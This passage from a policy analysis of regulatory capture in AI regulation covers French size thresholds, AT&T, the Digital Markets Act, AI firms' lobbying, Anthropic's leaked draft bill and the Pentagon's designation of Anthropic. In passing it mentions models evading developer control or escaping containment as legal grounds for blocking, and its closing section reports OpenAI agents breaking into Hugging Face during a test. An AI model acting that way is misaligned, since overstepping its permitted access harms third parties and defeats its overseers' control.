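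Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this gap to estimate what the duties cost. In most economies, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. France had a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. At every larger size, there were fewer firms than the smooth pattern predicted, which suggested that larger firms were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would. The shortfall matched the effect of a 2.3 per cent increase in the cost of each worker at these firms.

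The cost to the whole economy came to 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, and large firms also lost. Small firms gained because they were exempt from the duties and could hire more cheaply when large firms hired less. The size threshold therefore helped small firms rather than entrenching large ones. Its danger is that some of the firms stuck at 49 employees might otherwise have grown into serious competitors for the large ones.

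Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt that many firms were really stuck below the threshold. The bulge appears in tax returns, where employers state the size of their own workforce. It disappeared when they counted workers from social security records, which payroll software sends and employers can't easily change. A firm could employ 55 people, declare 48, and avoid setting up a works council, because officials rarely checked and in practice there were no penalties for a false figure. Firms that did this often kept growing.

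If that is right, the duties probably cost the economy much less than 3.4 per cent of national income. Firms evidently disliked the duties enough to lie, but the threshold did less harm because lying let them avoid it. Legislators writing AI rules must also choose what to count. Auditors check a company's revenue, whereas the developer itself adds up the operations used to train a model. A compute threshold may therefore lead to more false reporting of the kind seen in France than a revenue threshold would.

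### AT&T under two kinds of rule

Regulation at first protected the American telephone company AT&T and later held it back. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T accepted price controls and a duty to serve the public while officials kept competitors out. After 1934, companies needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to build long-distance lines between states. AT&T also barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to their telephones. In 1955 the FCC upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, but a court overturned the decision.

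A small company called MCI applied in 1963 to build a radio link between Chicago and St Louis, and the FCC took until 1969 to approve it. MCI had to wait because the government controlled who could enter the business, as it did with airlines, and not because of AT&T's duties.

Once competitors had arrived, the FCC regulated AT&T more strictly than them. From 1980 it classed AT&T as "dominant" and required it to submit new long-distance prices in advance and justify them with cost data. MCI and Sprint, which faced much lighter requirements, could see AT&T's planned prices, object to them, and adjust their own before AT&T's took effect. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to under 60 per cent a decade later, and in 1995 the FCC removed the extra duties.

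The extra duties do not explain the whole fall. A court settlement had broken up AT&T in 1984 and required its former local companies to connect customers to every long-distance company on equal terms. Before that, MCI's customers had to dial a long string of extra digits, and the change may well have helped MCI more than the duties on AT&T did. The duties may also have hurt callers by slowing AT&T's price cuts. But they clearly did not protect AT&T. Its rivals had more reason to want them kept, as Yandle's account of the bootleggers would suggest.

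### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies the same idea to technology companies. The European Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services if they are very large and many businesses depend on them to reach customers. In 2023 it designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, and in 2024 it added Booking. Since March 2024 the first six have had to follow rules that don't apply to their smaller competitors. For instance, Apple has to let other companies run app stores on iPhones, and new phones have to offer users a choice of browser.

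In April 2026 the Commission published its first review of the law. Its summary, European Commission (2026), reports that users increasingly choose alternative browsers and search engines as their defaults. New app stores and messaging apps have launched, and makers of earphones and smartwatches are getting better access to the gatekeepers' operating systems. The review drew on contributions from more than 450 parties, according to PocketGamer.biz's *EU's Digital Markets Act has "not yet reached its full potential"*.

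These changes are all in the direction the law intended, but they are weaker evidence than the privacy studies because the Commission is assessing its own law and the summary doesn't give the size of the changes. An app store that has opened may still attract hardly any customers, and a small browser's share could double from 1 to 2 per cent with little effect on Google. Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* also describes continuing problems with compliance and enforcement, which could explain modest results as easily as a flaw in the law's design.

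Still, nothing in the review suggests that designation has protected the gatekeepers from smaller companies. This is to be expected, because the Act requires them to open their products to competitors. Most AI safety laws would not. If a large developer has to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a start-up gains the small advantage of not having to file such reports, but it gains no access to the large developer's customers or computers.

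### Where computing costs already keep companies out

This evidence links concentration to rules that impose similar costs on companies of very different sizes or make customers nervous about dealing with small suppliers, and to rules that let officials control who may enter a market. The laws that made outside cigarette makers pay into escrow accounts belong with the first kind, because they raised small rivals' costs by design. The evidence does not link concentration to duties that fall only on the largest companies, although a threshold can slow down companies about to cross it.

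How much of this applies to AI depends on what a new company is trying to do. Even without any law, few companies could afford to train a leading model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the cost of the final training run for such a model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Other Epoch AI work, listed in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), finds that computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses.

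A $5 million audit adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million training run. If training costs grow by 3.5 times, the next run costs $1.75 billion and the audit adds 0.3 per cent. No company that can raise that much money will give up because of the audit. Safety duties are therefore unlikely to change the number of frontier developers, unless the duties involve long delays or an approval that officials can withhold.

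Thousands of other companies adapt existing models or build small ones cheaply. Computing is a smaller obstacle for them, but a fixed legal cost can decide whether they survive. A general law on AI use could affect them much as the privacy law affected small website suppliers. Suppose a hospital must prove that its diagnostic software is safe. It can buy from a large company that supplies 200 pages of documentation and has a legal department to answer questions, or from a start-up whose product is slightly better. The hospital's lawyers will probably prefer the large company, even if the law puts no duty on the start-up. Government-funded testing, or standard documents that any developer could use, would reduce the large company's advantage.

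The French experience probably applies less well to AI companies. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years, whereas a successful AI company may grow too fast to stop at a threshold. If its revenue is growing tenfold in a year, it passes from $500 million to $550 million in about two weeks. Few investors would want it to turn away customers to save $5 million. This cost matters more for a company that is growing slowly, or one that can stay below a compute threshold by training a slightly smaller model.

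Legislators who want more competition at the frontier would have to deal with access to computing. Many contributors to the EU's review of the Digital Markets Act asked for the law to cover AI and cloud computing, the renting out of computers. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing duties instead of widening the law, though it may still use its existing powers in those markets. If it made a large cloud company rent computers to rival AI developers on fair terms, a new developer could benefit far more than from an exemption from a safety audit, though it would still have to pay the rent.

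## What AI companies ask regulators for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful AI models. Critics have since cited the request as proof that leading AI companies want regulation because it shuts out rivals. If the critics are right, these companies can be expected to ask for duties with a high fixed cost and to resist exemptions for small firms. Companies that mainly want to avoid burdens are more likely to praise regulation in general while fighting particular bills, or to propose rules too weak to cost them much. Either kind of lobbying could lead to regulatory capture.

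### OpenAI's request for licences

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself. He said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects. A student with a small model would therefore have been exempt, while a company about to catch up with OpenAI would have needed a licence from an agency that already knew OpenAI's models well. This made it reasonable to suspect that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors.

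OpenAI's other lobbying does not fit the suspicion well. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials to weaken the AI Act and argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 and said that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

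OpenAI dropped the idea of a licence in 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models had begun to compete with its own. If it had wanted a licence to keep competitors out, it had more reason to want one in 2025 than in 2023. This doesn't prove that Altman was sincere in 2023. He may have expected a friendly agency at the time and a hostile one later, or he may have followed the political mood, which had turned against regulation.

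### Three state bills

Companies reveal more when they take a position on a bill with definite duties and fines.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (enacted in 2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Criticised |
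| RAISE Act, New York (signed in 2025) | Criticised an early version, then supported the signed law | Supported the signed law | Opposed |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. The final version of the bill exempted developers of cheaper models, and a large company that wanted to burden start-ups would have opposed that exemption. The large companies objected to the bill's duties instead, as firms do when they expect to bear the cost themselves.

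Even Anthropic asked legislators to lighten SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked them to limit the state's power to act before any harm had happened and to drop a planned new agency, and they largely agreed. It endorsed SB 53 a year later, but this was a smaller concession than it might seem, because it had published its own safety framework in 2023. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up. But the competitors subject to SB 53's heavier duties are OpenAI, Google and other giants, so if Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage, it was mostly over companies of its own size or larger.

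### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had advocated since June.

The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, no other agency or official could suspend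 a model.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developers and their models. The developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of the end of the assessment. As worded, this would allow an evaluator that found the risk on day 10 of a 60-day assessment to wait until day 63.

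The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would not override state laws on child safety and civil rights.

Safety campaigners, who had often been Anthropic's allies, reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main objections:

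- The evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
- The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
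- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, and the states would have lost much of their power to fill the gap.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

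Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply with objections. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He also said that federal rules should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. He promised to revise the wording so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

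Cimino defended the courts' role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that officials never do. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The defence of the thresholds is weaker than it looks, because California uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion for a different purpose. There they help to determine which dangers a company must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may act. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and disclosure can be far too high for an emergency power, since officials would have to show that a disaster of that size was imminent before they could stop it.

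Cimino's argument about abuse is stronger. An official who can halt any model at will can threaten a company for political reasons, and Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but wants officials to block first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. Blocking first would protect the public better in a real emergency. A rule that the block lapses after, say, ten days unless a judge extends it would address much of Anthropic's concern.

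The draft also asked for less than Anthropic had asked for in June. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes the accompanying proposal, which would let the government block a model on the basis of compulsory outside testing in four areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Under the October draft, a court would have to decide afresh whether to block a model, and one of the four areas, automated AI research, was no longer among the grounds for doing so.

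Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Four months later, the main accusation was that its rules were too weak. David Sacks's complaint that the bill would cover too many companies has some merit, but little else in the bill would keep newcomers out. Evaluators would certify themselves and compete on price, which would even make audits cheaper for start-ups.

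The draft has not become law. If it had passed in that form and kept a dangerous model on the market, it would have been a good example of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The revised FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, both public by early December, would let states keep stronger laws, so Anthropic has not got its way on that point.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and it may apply even if their motive is safety. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

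On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between companies, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. But Altman disagreed about the waiver, saying that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin, though it would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

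Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that a deal to slow progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country, but no court had certified such a class as of 3 October (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). That may be a weakness, because executives can publicly praise the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

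The older cases of protected companies suggest a reason to be suspicious of a waiver: only the state can grant it, and at first only a few companies would use it. Suppose four developers meet to discuss how to test whether a model can design a virus. The public gains, and no customer loses. But if they also agree at that meeting to release their next models in June instead of March, each saves the expense of racing the others, while subscribers pay for three more months of an older product. The delay might still be worth it for safety, but the companies would have decided that for everyone.

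A slowdown among the leaders, however, gives smaller rivals time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if the government also made everyone else slow down, or if the waiver let the four companies set standards that others then had to meet. Congress could reduce both dangers by opening the talks to any developer, publishing the minutes and excluding prices and release dates from the waiver. Excluding release dates would also rule out the coordinated slowdown, which would then need a public law.

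Such a waiver looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could collude and stifle competition. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy and asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. His question is a fair challenge to the view that they want it only for profit.

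The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. They would have little legal basis for objecting under American law. In a 1961 case, truckers sued a group of railways for campaigning to turn the public and lawmakers against them. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby together, even if they hope to damage a rival. If AI companies persuade Congress to pass a law that shuts out start-ups, an antitrust suit over the lobbying would therefore probably fail, so the problem would have to be stopped earlier, in the political process.

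### Money for lobbying and elections

AI lobbying grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. That year, senior European Commission officials held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with the industry.

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $300,000 on lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent around $26 million in 2025, though that covers every issue it lobbies on. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts while asking for different things, so the totals are a poor guide to whether a company wanted stricter or weaker rules.

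The aims of election spending are clearer. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up separate committees with tens of millions of dollars. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

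These figures cover only the early part of the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, when the committee opposing strict state laws had raised about six times what Anthropic gave to the other side. If leading companies and their investors generally saw safety laws as a profitable barrier to competition, more of the money should have gone to the side supporting those laws. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework, and some of its donors may sincerely believe that 50 sets of state rules would hurt small firms most. But a national framework can also replace strict state laws with a weak federal one.

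### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One thought developers weren't yet trying to build barriers because they had not turned their products into a successful business. Another said barriers made no sense when a training run cost a billion dollars.

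The first of these reasons no longer holds, since AI companies now sell products to hundreds of millions of people. The second still applies to the frontier but not to the many firms that adapt existing models. The experts also spoke before any American frontier law existed. Their answers are best read as a record of what informed people feared in early 2024.

They named agenda-setting more often than lobbying as a channel of influence. Agenda-setting means shaping what officials think the problem is. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) gives an example from the consultation on the EU's AI Act. Google urged prioritising privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data without seeing all of it, and noted that this would make it hard to give officials direct access to datasets.

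Thomas Metcalf is more worried about excessive rules. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract appears on Longterm Wiki, he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and that few writers have described the danger in detail. Dickinson summarises Metcalf's three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These reasons show that AI is vulnerable to capture, but not whether the rules will become stricter or looser as a result, because a company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to get either.

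Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to record what companies actually do. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

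They found 249 instances. The most common arguments in the articles were for weaker rules, on the grounds that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. None of the 27 mechanisms listed amounts to asking for strict laws that small rivals can't meet, although two cover dominant firms or industry groups that dictate standards. The study could therefore have missed some attempts to exclude rivals, but its results fit the fears of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed.

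The count doesn't measure how much capture there is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of those the researchers had gathered and 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Some mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do or breaking copyright law, may be harmful without changing policy, so they would not count as capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use.

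Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not control what officials know through comments alone. Companies may have more influence in private meetings, because these leave no such public record.

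### Why companies accuse one another of capture

Companies and investors can profit from accusing a competitor of seeking regulatory capture. Suppose an investor owns 40 start-ups and a proposed law would cost each of them $2 million a year, or $80 million in total. If the investor can persuade legislators that a giant AI company wrote the law to crush small firms, the law may fail, and a few articles and speeches cost far less than $80 million. The accusation also shifts legislators' attention from whether the models are dangerous to who would profit from the law.

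In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists to cast AI executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers seeking protection from competition. His firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in start-ups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, citing statements by Andreessen, his firm and others. They also warn that an accusation made while legislators are still debating can be premature.

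A company can profit from accusing regulators of protecting a rival and still be right, as MCI was about AT&T. But it should have to provide the same evidence as those it accuses. If it calls a bill a barrier to entry, it should be able to say which clause would raise a small firm's costs, by how much, and whether an exemption would solve the problem. If the bill exempts start-ups and the company still opposes it in their name, it probably has another reason, such as opposing any regulation of AI development, as Andreessen Horowitz openly does.

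Ball observes that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of asking for new barriers, and that capture need not involve corruption. Legislators who watch only for executives calling for licences may miss a company that gets an existing rule interpreted in its favour.

### Telling sincere support from self-interest

Executives' motives are hidden and usually mixed, but some evidence can still distinguish a company that wants safety rules for their own sake from one that wants them for profit.

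The most obvious way to judge a company's support for a duty is by what the company would lose under it. Support means little if the company already does what the duty requires, as Anthropic does with published safety frameworks. It means more if the company would lose money or control, for example through an audit by someone it can't choose. The October draft counts against Anthropic by this measure, because it let developers hire and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is harder to interpret, because it was a real cost but a company might also spend that money to win influence over later rules.

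A company's private requests are better evidence of what it wants from regulators than its speeches. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The leaked draft was valuable because it let outsiders compare Anthropic's June essay with the text it gave to Congress. Legislators could make such comparisons routine by publishing every draft and amendment a company sends them.

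Timing can also help in judging motives. Musk was warning about AI and calling for regulation years before he founded xAI, so his support for SB 1047 in 2024 can't have begun as a plan to protect that company. But he could be sincere about that kind of rule and self-interested about others. xAI later sued to stop Colorado's law on automated decisions, which regulated the use of AI rather than catastrophic risks.

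Legislators can also test a company's proposal by removing the part that benefits the company while keeping the protection for the public. For Anthropic's draft, that would mean letting the regulator assign the evaluators and leaving stronger state laws in force. For Altman's licence, it would have meant giving a newcomer's application the same deadline as OpenAI's and approving it automatically if the agency missed the deadline without finding a danger. A company that cares mainly about safety should still support the amended version, perhaps with complaints about the details, so withdrawing its support would show that it wanted the part that was removed.

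## How governments have acted against single AI companies, and what the law allows

A government can single out an AI company in four ways. A legislature can pass a statute that names it. The executive can issue an order against it or put it on a list under an existing law, as American regulators did with the insurer AIG. Officials can approve or delay its products one at a time. A prosecutor can sue it under a law that applies to everyone. Governments have used all four methods against AI companies since 2025. The methods differ in how much officials can bargain over and how easily a company can resist.

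### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of them. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

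On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On its face, this meant that a company making boots for the army couldn't use Claude to do its accounts. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate laws. The four measures have had different fates:

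| Measure | What the courts have done |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | A judge in San Francisco blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic | The same judge blocked it, and the government conceded that no statute supported it |
| Designation under a procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | The same judge struck it down in August |
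| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation abroad.

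Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought her injunction didn't cover the designation under the 2018 law, which only the D.C. Circuit appeals court could suspend. On 8 April that court declined to do so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing the department's AI suppliers during a war.

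In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found no basis for the main fear in Michael's memo, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The government no longer claimed otherwise. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model. The only remaining ground was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which rested on the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. She also noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The government plans to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

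On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. While the 2010 law covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their everyday meanings, under which a supplier that openly refuses to let its software do something can be a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

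Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure suppliers. The America First Policy Institute, which sides with the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a military that relies on a supplier can't accept uncertainty about whether the supplier will allow lawful uses.

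Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but they disagree about whether it may also issue an official warning about a supplier it rejects. Such a warning can drive away other customers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

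### Approving releases one model at a time

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence. According to Just Security, it couldn't lawfully have created one, because it relies on no statute that would authorise it.

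The government soon began to control releases anyway. Within two weeks it had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, in an episode the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". Later that month it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

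Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the White House was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as involuntary licensing. The MONITOR Act would give such a system a statutory basis.

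Nobody outside the process knows exactly what the criteria are. The administration finished a framework for testing models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered, according to hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

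A developer therefore has to negotiate how long it waits, which customers get access first and whether foreigners can use the model. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and a new model would raise that by a tenth. A 30-day delay would cost it about $82 million, so it would rather accept a condition that cost it $20 million than wait, even if it thought the condition pointless. Suing would take far longer than 30 days and would annoy the officials who will examine its next model.

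The James Madison Institute fears that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions, first for safety and later to restrict speech. Customers also have a stake, because a bank that gets a month's head start over a rival in using a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems first. Companies are eager to join the "trusted partner" programme that grants early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that they understand little about it.

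This is the private bargaining that critics of narrow rules predicted, even though no rule names a company. A developer could win a shorter wait than its rivals, and officials could make an unfriendly developer wait longer. Without published decisions, outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

### The bans on DeepSeek

Governments have used three of the four methods against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The first was enforcement of general privacy law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after judging the company's answers about its practices wholly inadequate. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February and let them resume in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. In the Korean case the company knew what it had to fix, which is an advantage of enforcing a general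 law.

Other governments issued orders about their own devices. Australia told its agencies in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, and Texas and New York State banned the app from theirs. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence act that names the company and requires the Defense Department to keep off its systems any AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it.

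Naming DeepSeek was quick, but it fit the risk poorly. The main worry was that the app sends data to China, where the government could demand it. Australia's order did not mention Alibaba, another Chinese company whose AI services raise the same worry. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and an agency can run a copy on its own computers without sending data abroad. A rule on where official data may go would have dealt with both problems.

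DeepSeek's competitors stood to gain from the bans. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled and urged restrictions on Chinese models. Italy, Australia and Texas had already acted by then, so OpenAI's request can't explain their bans. The request might have contributed to the American statute, which came later, but legislators had proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices in February, and their security concerns are enough to explain the statute.

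### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The attorney general chose the defendant, but a court will decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI can demand the state's evidence and answer it in public before it pays anything, whereas Anthropic saw the factual case for its designation only after suing.

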